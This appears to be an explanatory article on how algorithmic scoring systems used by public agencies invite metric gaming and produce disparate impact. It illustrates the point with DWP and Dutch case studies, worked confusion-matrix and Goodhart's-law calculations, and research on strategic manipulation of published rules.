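# Metric gaming and disparate impact in algorithmic decision systems

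## How does a public agency decide by score?

An algorithmic decision system turns data about a person into a score or category that an agency acts on, with or without human review. Tax authorities use these systems to choose which returns to audit, and benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to check. Courts use them to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and child protection services use them to decide which families a social worker should visit. Agencies usually adopt these systems because they have more cases than their staff can examine, and scores let them rank the cases.

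Two problems recur in these systems. Metric gaming means improving a measured number without advancing the goal it stands for. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. Both problems can arise without bad intent, from design choices that look routine, such as which past records a model learns from.

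Algorithmic decision systems can use simple or advanced technology. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) includes everything from a regression on a few fixed numbers to a large language model. Canada's federal rules are about as broad, covering everything from deterministic rules to advanced AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They apply even when an officer only sees a score while deciding.

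A Dutch case shows why it is sensible to count simple rules, as well as machine learning, as algorithmic decision systems. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, used a simple set of rules without machine learning to look for students receiving grants they were not due. The rules had three inputs: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher risk scores. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way, and that the rules contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. Nobody noticed the discrimination for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced EUR 61 million in compensation.

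### Investigation, rationing and amounts

Agencies put scores to different uses, and the use determines who suffers when the score is wrong.

Agencies use some scores to choose people to investigate or check. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was also testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions. DWP distinguishes these reviews, which check whether a claim is accurate, from fraud investigations. In a written answer in October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The distinction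 matters to claimants, but the system selects people for scrutiny in either case, and those whose claims were correct have the most to lose from a mistake.

When an agency uses a score to ration help, the person harmed is the one the score misses. An employment office with too few caseworkers, for example, may want to find the jobseekers in greatest need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) therefore measures success by the fraction of the truly worst-off people whom a system identifies, rather than by the average gain across all jobseekers. Some decisions combine help with a burden, as when a child-welfare hotline worker passes on a report about a child and the family faces an investigation but may also receive services.

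Agencies also use scores and formulas to decide who qualifies or how much they receive. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) plans to set budgets in a new way from April 2027 and, according to NDIS's *New way of planning*, was still recruiting participants to test it. NDIS's *a new way of planning* explains that officials must work out each budget by applying a method laid down in rules to the findings of a needs assessment. How automatic this will be is disputed. Guardian Australia, which saw an internal staff briefing, reported that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. NDIS's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025) describes the assessment tool as "not a computer algorithm" but an interview covering 12 domains of life, which only accredited assessors may conduct. The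 two accounts are compatible, because the NDIS is describing the interview and Guardian Australia the step from interview to budget.

### From goal to appeal

DWP has published a fairly detailed record of its advances model, so it is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. A person who has just claimed Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover costs before the first payment arrives. DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion.

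The process begins with a **goal**, which is what the agency wants to achieve and often cannot measure directly. Here the goal is to pay people who qualify and refuse people who are lying. DWP's files do not record who is lying, so the department needs a **target**, the measured quantity that a model or an organisation tries to optimise. For a model that learns from examples, the target is a **label**, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, describes a label drawn from the outcomes of past advances and a performance check that counts a referral as correct if an official refused the payment. A refusal is thus a **proxy** for fraud, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect, because an official can refuse a muddled but honest request or approve a well-prepared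 false one.

The agency next needs past data, meaning old requests with their claim characteristics and outcomes. DWP has withheld the details of its dataset. Many smaller agencies have no suitable data of their own. Liu and colleagues point out that these agencies often buy a model from a vendor or use a public one, with reported accuracy measured on a different population.

Another weakness of past data is that earlier decisions shaped them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (2026) describes this problem for the child-welfare hotline. The worker needs to know how likely a new report about the child is within six months if nobody investigates now. In notation, the target is E[Y(0) | X], where X is the information about the case, Y is the later outcome, and the zero means "without intervention". For families the agency investigated, the records show what happened after an investigation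 and perhaps after services, which may be quite different from what would have happened without them. A benefit agency has a similar problem, because it learns whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checked.

The agency uses the data to build the **model**, the rule that links characteristics to outcomes. DWP's model is a classifier that sorts requests into high risk and the rest. It gives each new request a **score**, the probability of fraud. A **threshold** then converts the score into an action. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, requests above the threshold go to DWP staff for review. No statistical method can determine where the threshold should be. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people, so somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable to catch more fraud.

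This division of labour is unusually clear in American courts. *Triage Score* (2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest-type offence, each from 1 to 6. It also adds a yes-or-no flag for violence. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own framework, based on local circumstances and values, to turn them into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring.

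After the system applies the threshold, an official acts on the case. At DWP, an employee examines the flagged request and approves or declines it without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in control cases so that a referral alone does not imply guilt. A judge using the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, receives the scores, the inputs and the recommendation together. Human discretion can also cancel out a system's effect. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker.

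The last step is the **appeal**. A claimant can challenge a refused advance in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model. Honest claimants whom the model flags are harmed, though DWP's figures suggest the harm is small for those it goes on to pay, with a median delay of one day. The outcomes of all these decisions may then return to the dataset for the next round of training. This would start a feedback loop, where the system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

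### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit claims, of which 500 are seriously wrong. Its model flags 1,000 claims for checking, and 300 of those are seriously wrong.

The other numbers follow by subtraction. Of the 1,000 flagged claims, 700 had no serious error. Of the 500 seriously wrong claims, the model missed 200. The remaining 8,800 claims had no serious error, and the model did not flag them. Statisticians call a table of these counts a confusion matrix.

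| | Seriously wrong | Not seriously wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 700 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 8,800 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Several rates come out of this one table, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line:

- Selection rate, the share of all claims that the system picks out: 1,000 / 10,000 = 10%.
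- Base rate, the share of all claims that truly have the problem: 500 / 10,000 = 5%.
- False discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that the system flagged wrongly: 700 / 1,000 = 70%.
- False positive rate, the share of claims without the problem that the system flagged: 700 / 9,500 = about 7.4%.
- False negative rate, the share of claims with the problem that the system missed: 200 / 500 = 40%.

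The 70% and the 7.4% describe the same 700 people. An agency defending its model will tend to quote the smaller figure and a campaign group the larger one, and both will be correct. The gap arises because serious errors are rare, so that even a small fraction of the 9,500 sound claims outnumbers the errors caught. In symbols:

false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − base rate) / selection rate

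With the numbers above, the false discovery rate is 0.0737 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 0.70, or 70%. If only 200 claims in 10,000 were seriously wrong and the model kept the same false positive and false negative rates, it would flag about 842 claims, 722 of them wrongly, and the false discovery rate would rise to 86%. The same model can therefore look much worse in a district where fewer claims are seriously wrong.

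Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the model is right about 9,100 claims in 10,000, or 91%, while an agency that checked nobody would be right about 95%. Comparing the model with random checking is more informative. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 50 serious errors, and the model finds six times as many. DWP estimates that its advances model has 2.9 times the yield of a random comparison sample.

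A false discovery rate of 70% is also plausible. DWP justified scoring all Housing Benefit claimants by citing a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. After three years of real use, the figure was one in three, according to data that Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, obtained and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The false discovery rate had therefore risen from about 33% to about 67%.

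An agency can rarely fill in the whole table. It knows the top row because it checked those claims, but it has to estimate the bottom row. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk advance requests to officials to watch for missed fraud. However, its most senior official told Parliament in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what proportion of requests is fraudulent. The department instead infers the amount of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024/25 ranges from £0 to £60 million. It can count the requests flagged by the model that officials rejected, around 7,000 over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

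### When the target is "errors found"

The law separates two ways in which such a system can disadvantage a group. **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected trait, for instance by adding points for ethnicity. **Disparate impact**, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means that a neutral rule affects groups unevenly, even if the trait is not an input. Where the law covers disparate impact, it is unlawful only if the agency cannot justify it. DWP's advances model shows how such an effect can appear for nationality, which the department does not count as a protected trait. The model referred requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, while officials refused the referred requests at about the same rate in both groups. The watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, IMA (2026), had received assurance that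 nationality "is not a risk factor in the model".

Suppose that 2,000 of the invented agency's 10,000 claims come from disabled people. Serious errors occur in 5% of claims from disabled and non-disabled people alike. Minor slips, such as an out-of-date form or a discrepancy of a few pounds, are far more common among disabled claimants, because their claims involve more paperwork. The original model looks for serious errors and flags 10% of each group. Of the 700 people it flags who have made no serious error, 100 have made a minor slip.

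Now the agency's managers ask for a simpler target: errors found, of any size. It is easy to count and it sounds like the goal. The agency retrains the model on that label, still with room for 1,000 checks, and the model learns that claims with many supporting documents usually contain some mistake. The results might look like this:

| | Target: serious errors | Target: errors found |
|---|---|---|
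| Errors of any size found | 400 | 700 |
| Serious errors found | 300 | 180 |
| Disabled claimants flagged | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
| Other claimants flagged | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| False positive rate for serious error, disabled claimants | 7.4% | 28.4% |
| False positive rate for serious error, other claimants | 7.4% | 3.7% |

The agency has improved by three quarters on its own measure, but it now catches 40% fewer of the errors it set out to catch. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once someone uses it for control. The same change has made disabled claimants six times as likely as other claimants to face a check. The model has no field for disability, but the number of documents acts as a proxy for it.

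A monthly count of errors found would not show either effect. The agency would have to record the size of each error to see the first, and know which claimants are disabled to see the second. Agencies often lack information about disability. In its own assessment, DWP could test only one protected trait, age, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions.

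## Why does pursuing a measured target lead away from the goal?

The benefit agency in the example above became worse at finding serious errors once its managers asked it to find errors of any size. Three well-known statements describe this kind of failure. Writers often treat them as one law, but their claims differ.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".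 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social statistics, argued that the more an indicator matters to decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities, though Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with making it popular.

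Goodhart's statement is about prediction, and says that a pattern in the data tends to fail when a policymaker relies on it, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's law is about people and covers two harms: the number becomes less trustworthy, and the work itself gets worse. Goodhart wrote "tend" and Campbell wrote "the more", so both allow for exceptions and degrees. Strathern's sentence allows for neither, so a single target that remained a good measure would refute it.

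### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The public-service examples here are invented.

**Regressional** failure happens because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a city inspects the ten schools with the worst exam results this year, some will be ordinary schools that had an unlucky year.

**Extremal** failure happens when selecting for extreme values of a measure picks out unusual cases where the pattern seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. A tax authority might learn from ordinary returns that large deductions relative to income often mean a mistake. But the returns with the very highest ratios may come mostly from people whose income collapsed through illness and whose deductions are genuine.

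**Causal** failure happens when an agency breaks the link between a measure and its goal by acting on the measure. Suppose jobseekers who attend more appointments find work sooner because motivated people do both. If the employment office makes appointments compulsory, attendance will rise, but employment may not. This can happen even if the office measured the original correlation perfectly.

**Adversarial** failure comes from other people pursuing their own aims. A contractor paid per home visit can split one long visit into two short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to an incentive "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. People can also exploit a measure without being offered a reward, for example when an applicant learns which answers lower a risk score.

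The remedy depends on the mechanism. More accurate measurement reduces regressional failure, but the employment office would gain nothing by recording attendance more accurately.

### What selection costs when errors are normal

Regressional failure is simple enough to calculate. Let G be the goal, such as a family's true need for help, and let M be the agency's measure of it:

M = G + ξ

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The two then play identical roles in the sum. If all we know is that M equals some number m, we must expect the same amount from each, and the two amounts must add up to m. Therefore:

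E[G | M = m] = m/2

A family with a measured need of 3 has, on average, a true need of 1.5.

Suppose the agency helps the 1% of families with the highest M. The top 1% of a normal distribution with variance 1 has an average of 2.67. M has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41, and the selected families have an average M of 1.41 × 2.67 = 3.77. Their average G is half of that, about 1.9. If the agency could select families by G instead, their average G would be about 2.7.

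The agency therefore gets 71% of the best possible result, matching the 0.71 correlation between M and G. Choosing families at random would give an average of 0, so the measure is still very useful despite the loss.

The measured need of the selected families is also misleading, because it is on average twice their true need. If the agency did nothing for them and measured them again with new, independent errors, their average score would fall from 3.8 to 1.9. Managers could easily mistake that fall for the effect of a successful programme.

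Within the selected 1%, the correlation between M and G drops from 0.71 to about 0.30, so the measure is a poor guide to which of these families need help most. Stricter selection still raises average G, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation shrinks towards zero while the goal keeps improving.

They also drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the slope of 1/2 becomes:

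(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that selecting on a measured score still advances the goal when the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise, the slope of the goal against the score can be negative. For example, if families' need has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so families with higher scores need less help on average. This could happen if an agency estimated need by counting requests for help and the neediest families were the least able to ask.

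### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. But many real quantities have heavier tails, so extreme values are much more common, which can reverse the benefit of strict selection.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims with true overpayments spread evenly between £0 and £1,000. Its records are accurate except for 20 random claims, where a typing error shows an overpayment of more than £10,000. If the agency inspects the 500 claims with the largest recorded overpayments, their true overpayments average about £957. If it inspects only the top 20, all of them are claims with typing errors, and their expected average true overpayment is £500, the same as for claims chosen at random.

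El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general version. In one of their models, goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected cases first rises, then falls back towards the average for all cases. Among the top cases, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative.

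This happens because, under a power law, an error known to exceed some high value x is expected to exceed it by an amount proportional to x. A case with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold than a case with a high G, so if it passes, it tends to pass by a wider margin and rank higher.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to derive a rough limit on how selective an agency should be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal in the whole population, selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about half the population, and at 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no social measure is likely to reach.

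Those figures depend on the goal having a fixed maximum and the errors having none, so they don't apply to every score. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both the goal and the errors power-law distributions, with a thinner tail for the goal, selection in their example became harmful only when it was strict enough to pick about one case in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, strict selection works very well. An agency looking for a few enormous frauds in records with only small errors should start with the largest amounts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also treats heavy-tailed goals with lighter-tailed errors as the favourable case.

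Other work also shows that the effect of selection depends on the tails of the error and the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the training of language models, but two of its theorems, which assume that error and goal are independent, apply to any selection by threshold. If the error's tail is heavy and the goal's is sufficiently lighter, extreme selection brings the average goal value back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Extreme selection then drives the goal to its minimum, so the agency would do better to choose at random. They list measuring the tails in real applications as future work.

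A system that changes the people it serves can also fail badly, even if its measure initially correlates well with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift with exposure. The measure used to choose the program's settings underestimated that shift. Across 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that this is a toy model, but it illustrates why a test on old data can miss what happens after launch.

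### Effort moves to what managers count

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of a job. The standard account is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which presents an economic model of a worker with several tasks.

Managers can count the cases a caseworker closes, but they cannot count the work of checking that decisions are right. Let t₁ be the hours spent closing cases and t₂ the hours spent checking. In the simplest version, the personal burden of working, C, depends only on total hours. On a fixed wage, the caseworker is content to work 40 hours and does not mind how they are divided, so a manager can ask for 20 hours of each.

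Now the managers add a bonus worth α for each hour of closing cases. The caseworker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise:

α·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from checking to closing adds α to the caseworker's pay and takes no extra effort, because total hours stay the same. The caseworker therefore stops checking and spends every hour closing cases, however small the bonus. If the bonus also leads the caseworker to work 45 hours, the time spent closing cases rises from 20 hours to 45. If unchecked decisions are worthless, the agency pays more than before for work that no longer has any value.

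In a model where no one lies or manipulates records, Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. This was surprising because simpler models had implied that employers should reward whatever they could measure well.

The complete collapse of checking depends on the model's assumptions. A caseworker who cares about accuracy will move fewer hours away from checking, and if checking carefully prevents cases from coming back, a bonus for closed cases may even encourage it. Managers can also give the two tasks to different people and pay a bonus only for the measurable one. The model's prediction is most worrying where one person must do both tasks and quality is hard to see, as in much casework.

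### Does every target become a bad measure?

The popular claim is partly right, because selecting on an imperfect measure nearly always picks up some of its errors, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant regard as unavoidable. But the measure can still be useful, and pursuing it need not harm the goal. In the normal case above, a measure with a correlation of only 0.71 gave the agency most of what perfect knowledge would have given. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mainly about much larger risks, also rejects the idea that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always makes results worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

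Education provides similar evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers followed a protocol based on student data, and graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. They contrast it with Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had weak or no effects on student success. The two programmes served different students and the studies used different methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Still, the Georgia trial shows that acting on numbers can improve outcomes. It also measured whether the outcome improved, which is what an agency most needs to know.

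DWP's advances model is weaker evidence. It beats random checking at finding requests that officials then refuse, but a refusal is only a proxy for fraud.

The mathematics suggests that a target is likely to help under several conditions. The most basic is that improving the measure should itself advance the goal, or at least that the measure and the goal should share causes that the agency's action leaves intact. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends working out this causal link and imagining how people might game the measure before adopting it.

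Using several measures also helps if their errors are independent. In the normal example, averaging four such measures would cut the error variance from 1 to 1/4, raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89, and raise the average G among the top 1% from 1.9 to 2.4. Four measures taken from the same case notes would help less because they would share many of the same mistakes. Multiple measures also reduce the multitask problem by covering more of the job. As Manheim points out, a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic gets no credit for teaching science or art, and even a rough measure of the neglected subjects can help.

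Moderate pressure is safer than extreme pressure when large errors are possible. The agency with 20 typing errors did well when it inspected 500 claims and badly when it inspected 20. It could also have rejected impossible amounts before ranking the claims. Manheim suggests using a measure to set a standard or provide a limited reward, instead of asking people to maximise it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain conditions, some proxy improves results if an AI agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, but this does not guarantee that an agency has found such a proxy.

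Gaming doesn't have to ruin a prediction if the agency can anticipate it. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) show how to correct a score when the agency knows how hard it is for each person to manipulate the data. But people in their model still spend effort on manipulation that gains them nothing, and real agencies seldom know how hard manipulation is for each person.

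Managers can also monitor how behaviour changes, add human judgement, vary the measures at random or keep them secret. Each option has drawbacks. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness, and that measures chosen by public authorities must meet a higher standard of fairness than those chosen by private businesses. If a benefit agency hides its criteria, they may be harder to game, but honest claimants will also find it harder to understand why the agency selected them.

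## What do people do when they know what is being scored?

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a selective school could use the number of books at home to help predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents found out, they could fill their attics with cheap books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how people respond to a published rule. The model covers the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure, and much later research builds on it.

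### The agency moves first

The model is a game with two moves. The agency publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, which are the recorded facts about them. Each person sees the rule and can then change some features at a cost. Let x be a person's original features, y the features the agency sees, and c(x, y) the cost of getting from one to the other. If acceptance is worth V, and f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the person chooses y to maximise:

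V·f(y) − c(x, y)

People change only as much as they need to and spend no more than V. The agency wants its decision to be right about x, the original features, and it chooses its rule knowing how people will respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts.

Suppose applicants qualify for a grant if their true score is at least 50 points. The grant is worth 200 to each of them, and raising a score by one point costs 10. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 20 points to get the grant, assuming that those who would just break even go ahead. If the agency accepts everyone who shows 50 points, people with true scores as low as 30 will get in. If it raises the cutoff to 70, only people with true scores of at least 50 will get in. The agency then again accepts exactly those who qualify, even though everyone knows the rule.

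Hardt and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm that learns from examples can bring an agency close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of costs, such as the price of extra books. For costs in general, no fast algorithm can reliably get close unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the spammers' costs partly wrong.

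This accuracy makes grants harder for honest applicants to get. With the bar at 70, someone with a true score of 60 has to spend 100 on gaming to get a grant they already deserve. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to pay to be accepted. They prove, under fairly general assumptions, that an agency which makes its rule more accurate by guarding against gaming also increases this burden. They suggest that an agency distributing disaster aid should choose an intermediate bar, because people in need are least able to change their features, but false claims use up aid.

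### Gaming and real improvement

In the grant example, all the effort is wasted. But people sometimes respond to a score by developing the qualities the agency is looking for. A borrower who wants a better credit score, for instance, may start paying bills on time. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when an evaluator can design a rule that rewards this kind of effort over gaming.

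The main example is a teacher who gives a student a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher sees the marks but not how the student got them.

Suppose a student has a test and one other piece of work. An hour of study adds 2 marks to each, and an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to just one. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns 3 marks an hour and study earns 2, so the student cheats. If each piece counts for half, study still earns 2 but cheating earns only 1.5, so the student studies. The student also studies at any other test weight between one third and two thirds.

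Now suppose each shortcut adds 5 marks an hour. The student can replace two hours of study, which would add 4 marks to each piece, with one hour of cheating and one of copying, which add 5 to each. No choice of weights can make study the best option, because the swap improves both marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can encourage the effort it wants with a weighted sum of the features if people can't make such a swap. Otherwise, a more complex formula won't help, and the evaluator needs to measure something different. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who do not fully understand the rule.

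Some responses are neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that a child-welfare risk score may discourage families from using food stamps or public housing if the score counts these as signs of risk. A family that avoids help for this reason lowers its score but may be worse off.

Gaming a score can lead to a better decision if the score measures something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, imagine a parole board that wants to prevent violent crime but uses a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. A nonviolent prisoner who is likely to be rearrested for drugs might hide an addiction to get a lower score. The prediction would be wrong, but the board would release a prisoner who isn't violent, which it was willing to do.

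### When gaming costs some people more

In the grant example, everyone found it equally hard to gain a point, but in practice people differ in money, time and knowledge of the system. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study what happens when one group can change its features more easily than another. Their example is American university applicants who pay for courses that teach test-taking tricks. The same fee is also a bigger sacrifice for a poorer family.

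Suppose a point still costs group A 10 but costs group B 20. The grant is worth 200 to everyone, so members of A can gain up to 20 points and members of B up to 10. Both groups qualify at a true score of 50. The agency has to use one bar for everybody, since a separate bar for a protected group would generally be disparate treatment. The table gives the true scores of the people it gets wrong:

| Bar | A wrongly accepted | B wrongly accepted | B wrongly refused |
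|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 to 49 | 40 to 49 | none |
| 60 | 40 to 49 | none | none |
| 65 | 45 to 49 | none | 50 to 54 |
| 70 | none | none | 50 to 59 |

The agency accepts every qualified member of A at any of these bars. If it raises the bar to 70 to stop gaming by A, it refuses every member of B with a true score from 50 to 59, even though it accepts equally qualified members of A. This happens even though the rule does not use group membership.

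A bar below 60 or above 70 only adds mistakes, so a sensible agency will choose one in between. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, the agency's best rule wrongly accepts only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly refuses only members of the group with higher costs, whatever weight the agency gives to each kind of mistake.

Members of B who get in also bear higher costs. Suppose the qualified people in each group have true scores spread evenly from 50 to 99. With the bar at 60, the social burden is 11 for A and 22 for B. Raising the bar to 70 makes it 42 for A and 84 for B, so the gap grows from 11 to 42. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the bar widens this gap whenever one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's.

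Milli and colleagues also show that the gap in burden between groups can grow when raising a score costs both groups the same, if qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the score required for a loan increased the burden more for creditworthy Black borrowers than for creditworthy white ones. The study used real scores but assumed the cost of raising them, so it doesn't show how much borrowers actually spend.

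Hu and colleagues prove that helping group B with its costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In the grant example, suppose the agency won't refuse anyone who qualifies, so it sets the bar at 60 and tolerates some gaming by A. If it then pays half of B's costs, a point costs everyone 10, and the agency can raise the bar to 70 without refusing any qualified person. A member of B with a true score of 60, who used to spend nothing, now has to spend 100, and one with a true score of 55 has to spend 150 instead of 100. Members of A with true scores from 50 to 69 also have to spend more, and those from 40 to 49 no longer get the grant. The agency now makes no mistakes, but no applicant is better off.

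New technology can quickly change how much effort it takes to raise a score. A language model, for example, can draft a fluent supporting statement in seconds. If all applicants use one equally well, a fluent statement will no longer help an agency tell them apart. If only some do and the agency raises its standards in response, it will probably refuse qualified people who wrote their own, judging by the model of Hu and colleagues.

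### Evidence from the field

Both applicants and officials can game a score. In Colombia, the government used a poverty score to decide who could receive social benefits, and the distribution of scores changed after local officials learned the formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate by Camacho and Conover (2011) that the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and borrowing and lending children, presumably to make their households look poorer. Caseworkers who fill in housing assessments can similarly adjust the answers.

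People may also react to a question without knowing any scoring formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others (2018) in which a census added a question about owning a flat-screen television. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem less wealthy.

Neither case shows what would have happened with a better rule. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as how often they called or texted, but not what they said or wrote. The app resembled those that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan, but it paid small rewards instead of lending money.

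The researchers first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, they paid randomly chosen participants for a single behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each evening text message. In control weeks, participants got a small payment without having to change anything. People changed their texting much more readily than their calling, and simple counts more readily than complicated patterns, such as variation in call length.

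In other weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about US$10, if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly varied two things:

- The app used either a standard machine-learning rule or a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for gaming.
- Participants either learned only which trait the app was looking for, or also saw the formula in plain words with a calculator for trying out different behaviours.

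The robust rule uses the measured costs. In the simplest case, the score is β₀ + βx, where x is the number of texts a person sends, β is the reward for each text and β₀ is a constant. If the cost of changing behaviour rises with the square of the change, a person sends β/c extra texts, where c measures how hard it is for them to change. The agency then sees:

β₀ + β(x + β/c)

A standard method chooses β as if the extra β/c did not exist. The robust method chooses the β that will predict best after people have responded. If c were the same for everyone, the agency could correct for gaming by lowering β₀. The agency loses accuracy because c varies, with some people finding it easier than others to change their behaviour. The same variation caused the errors in the grant example.

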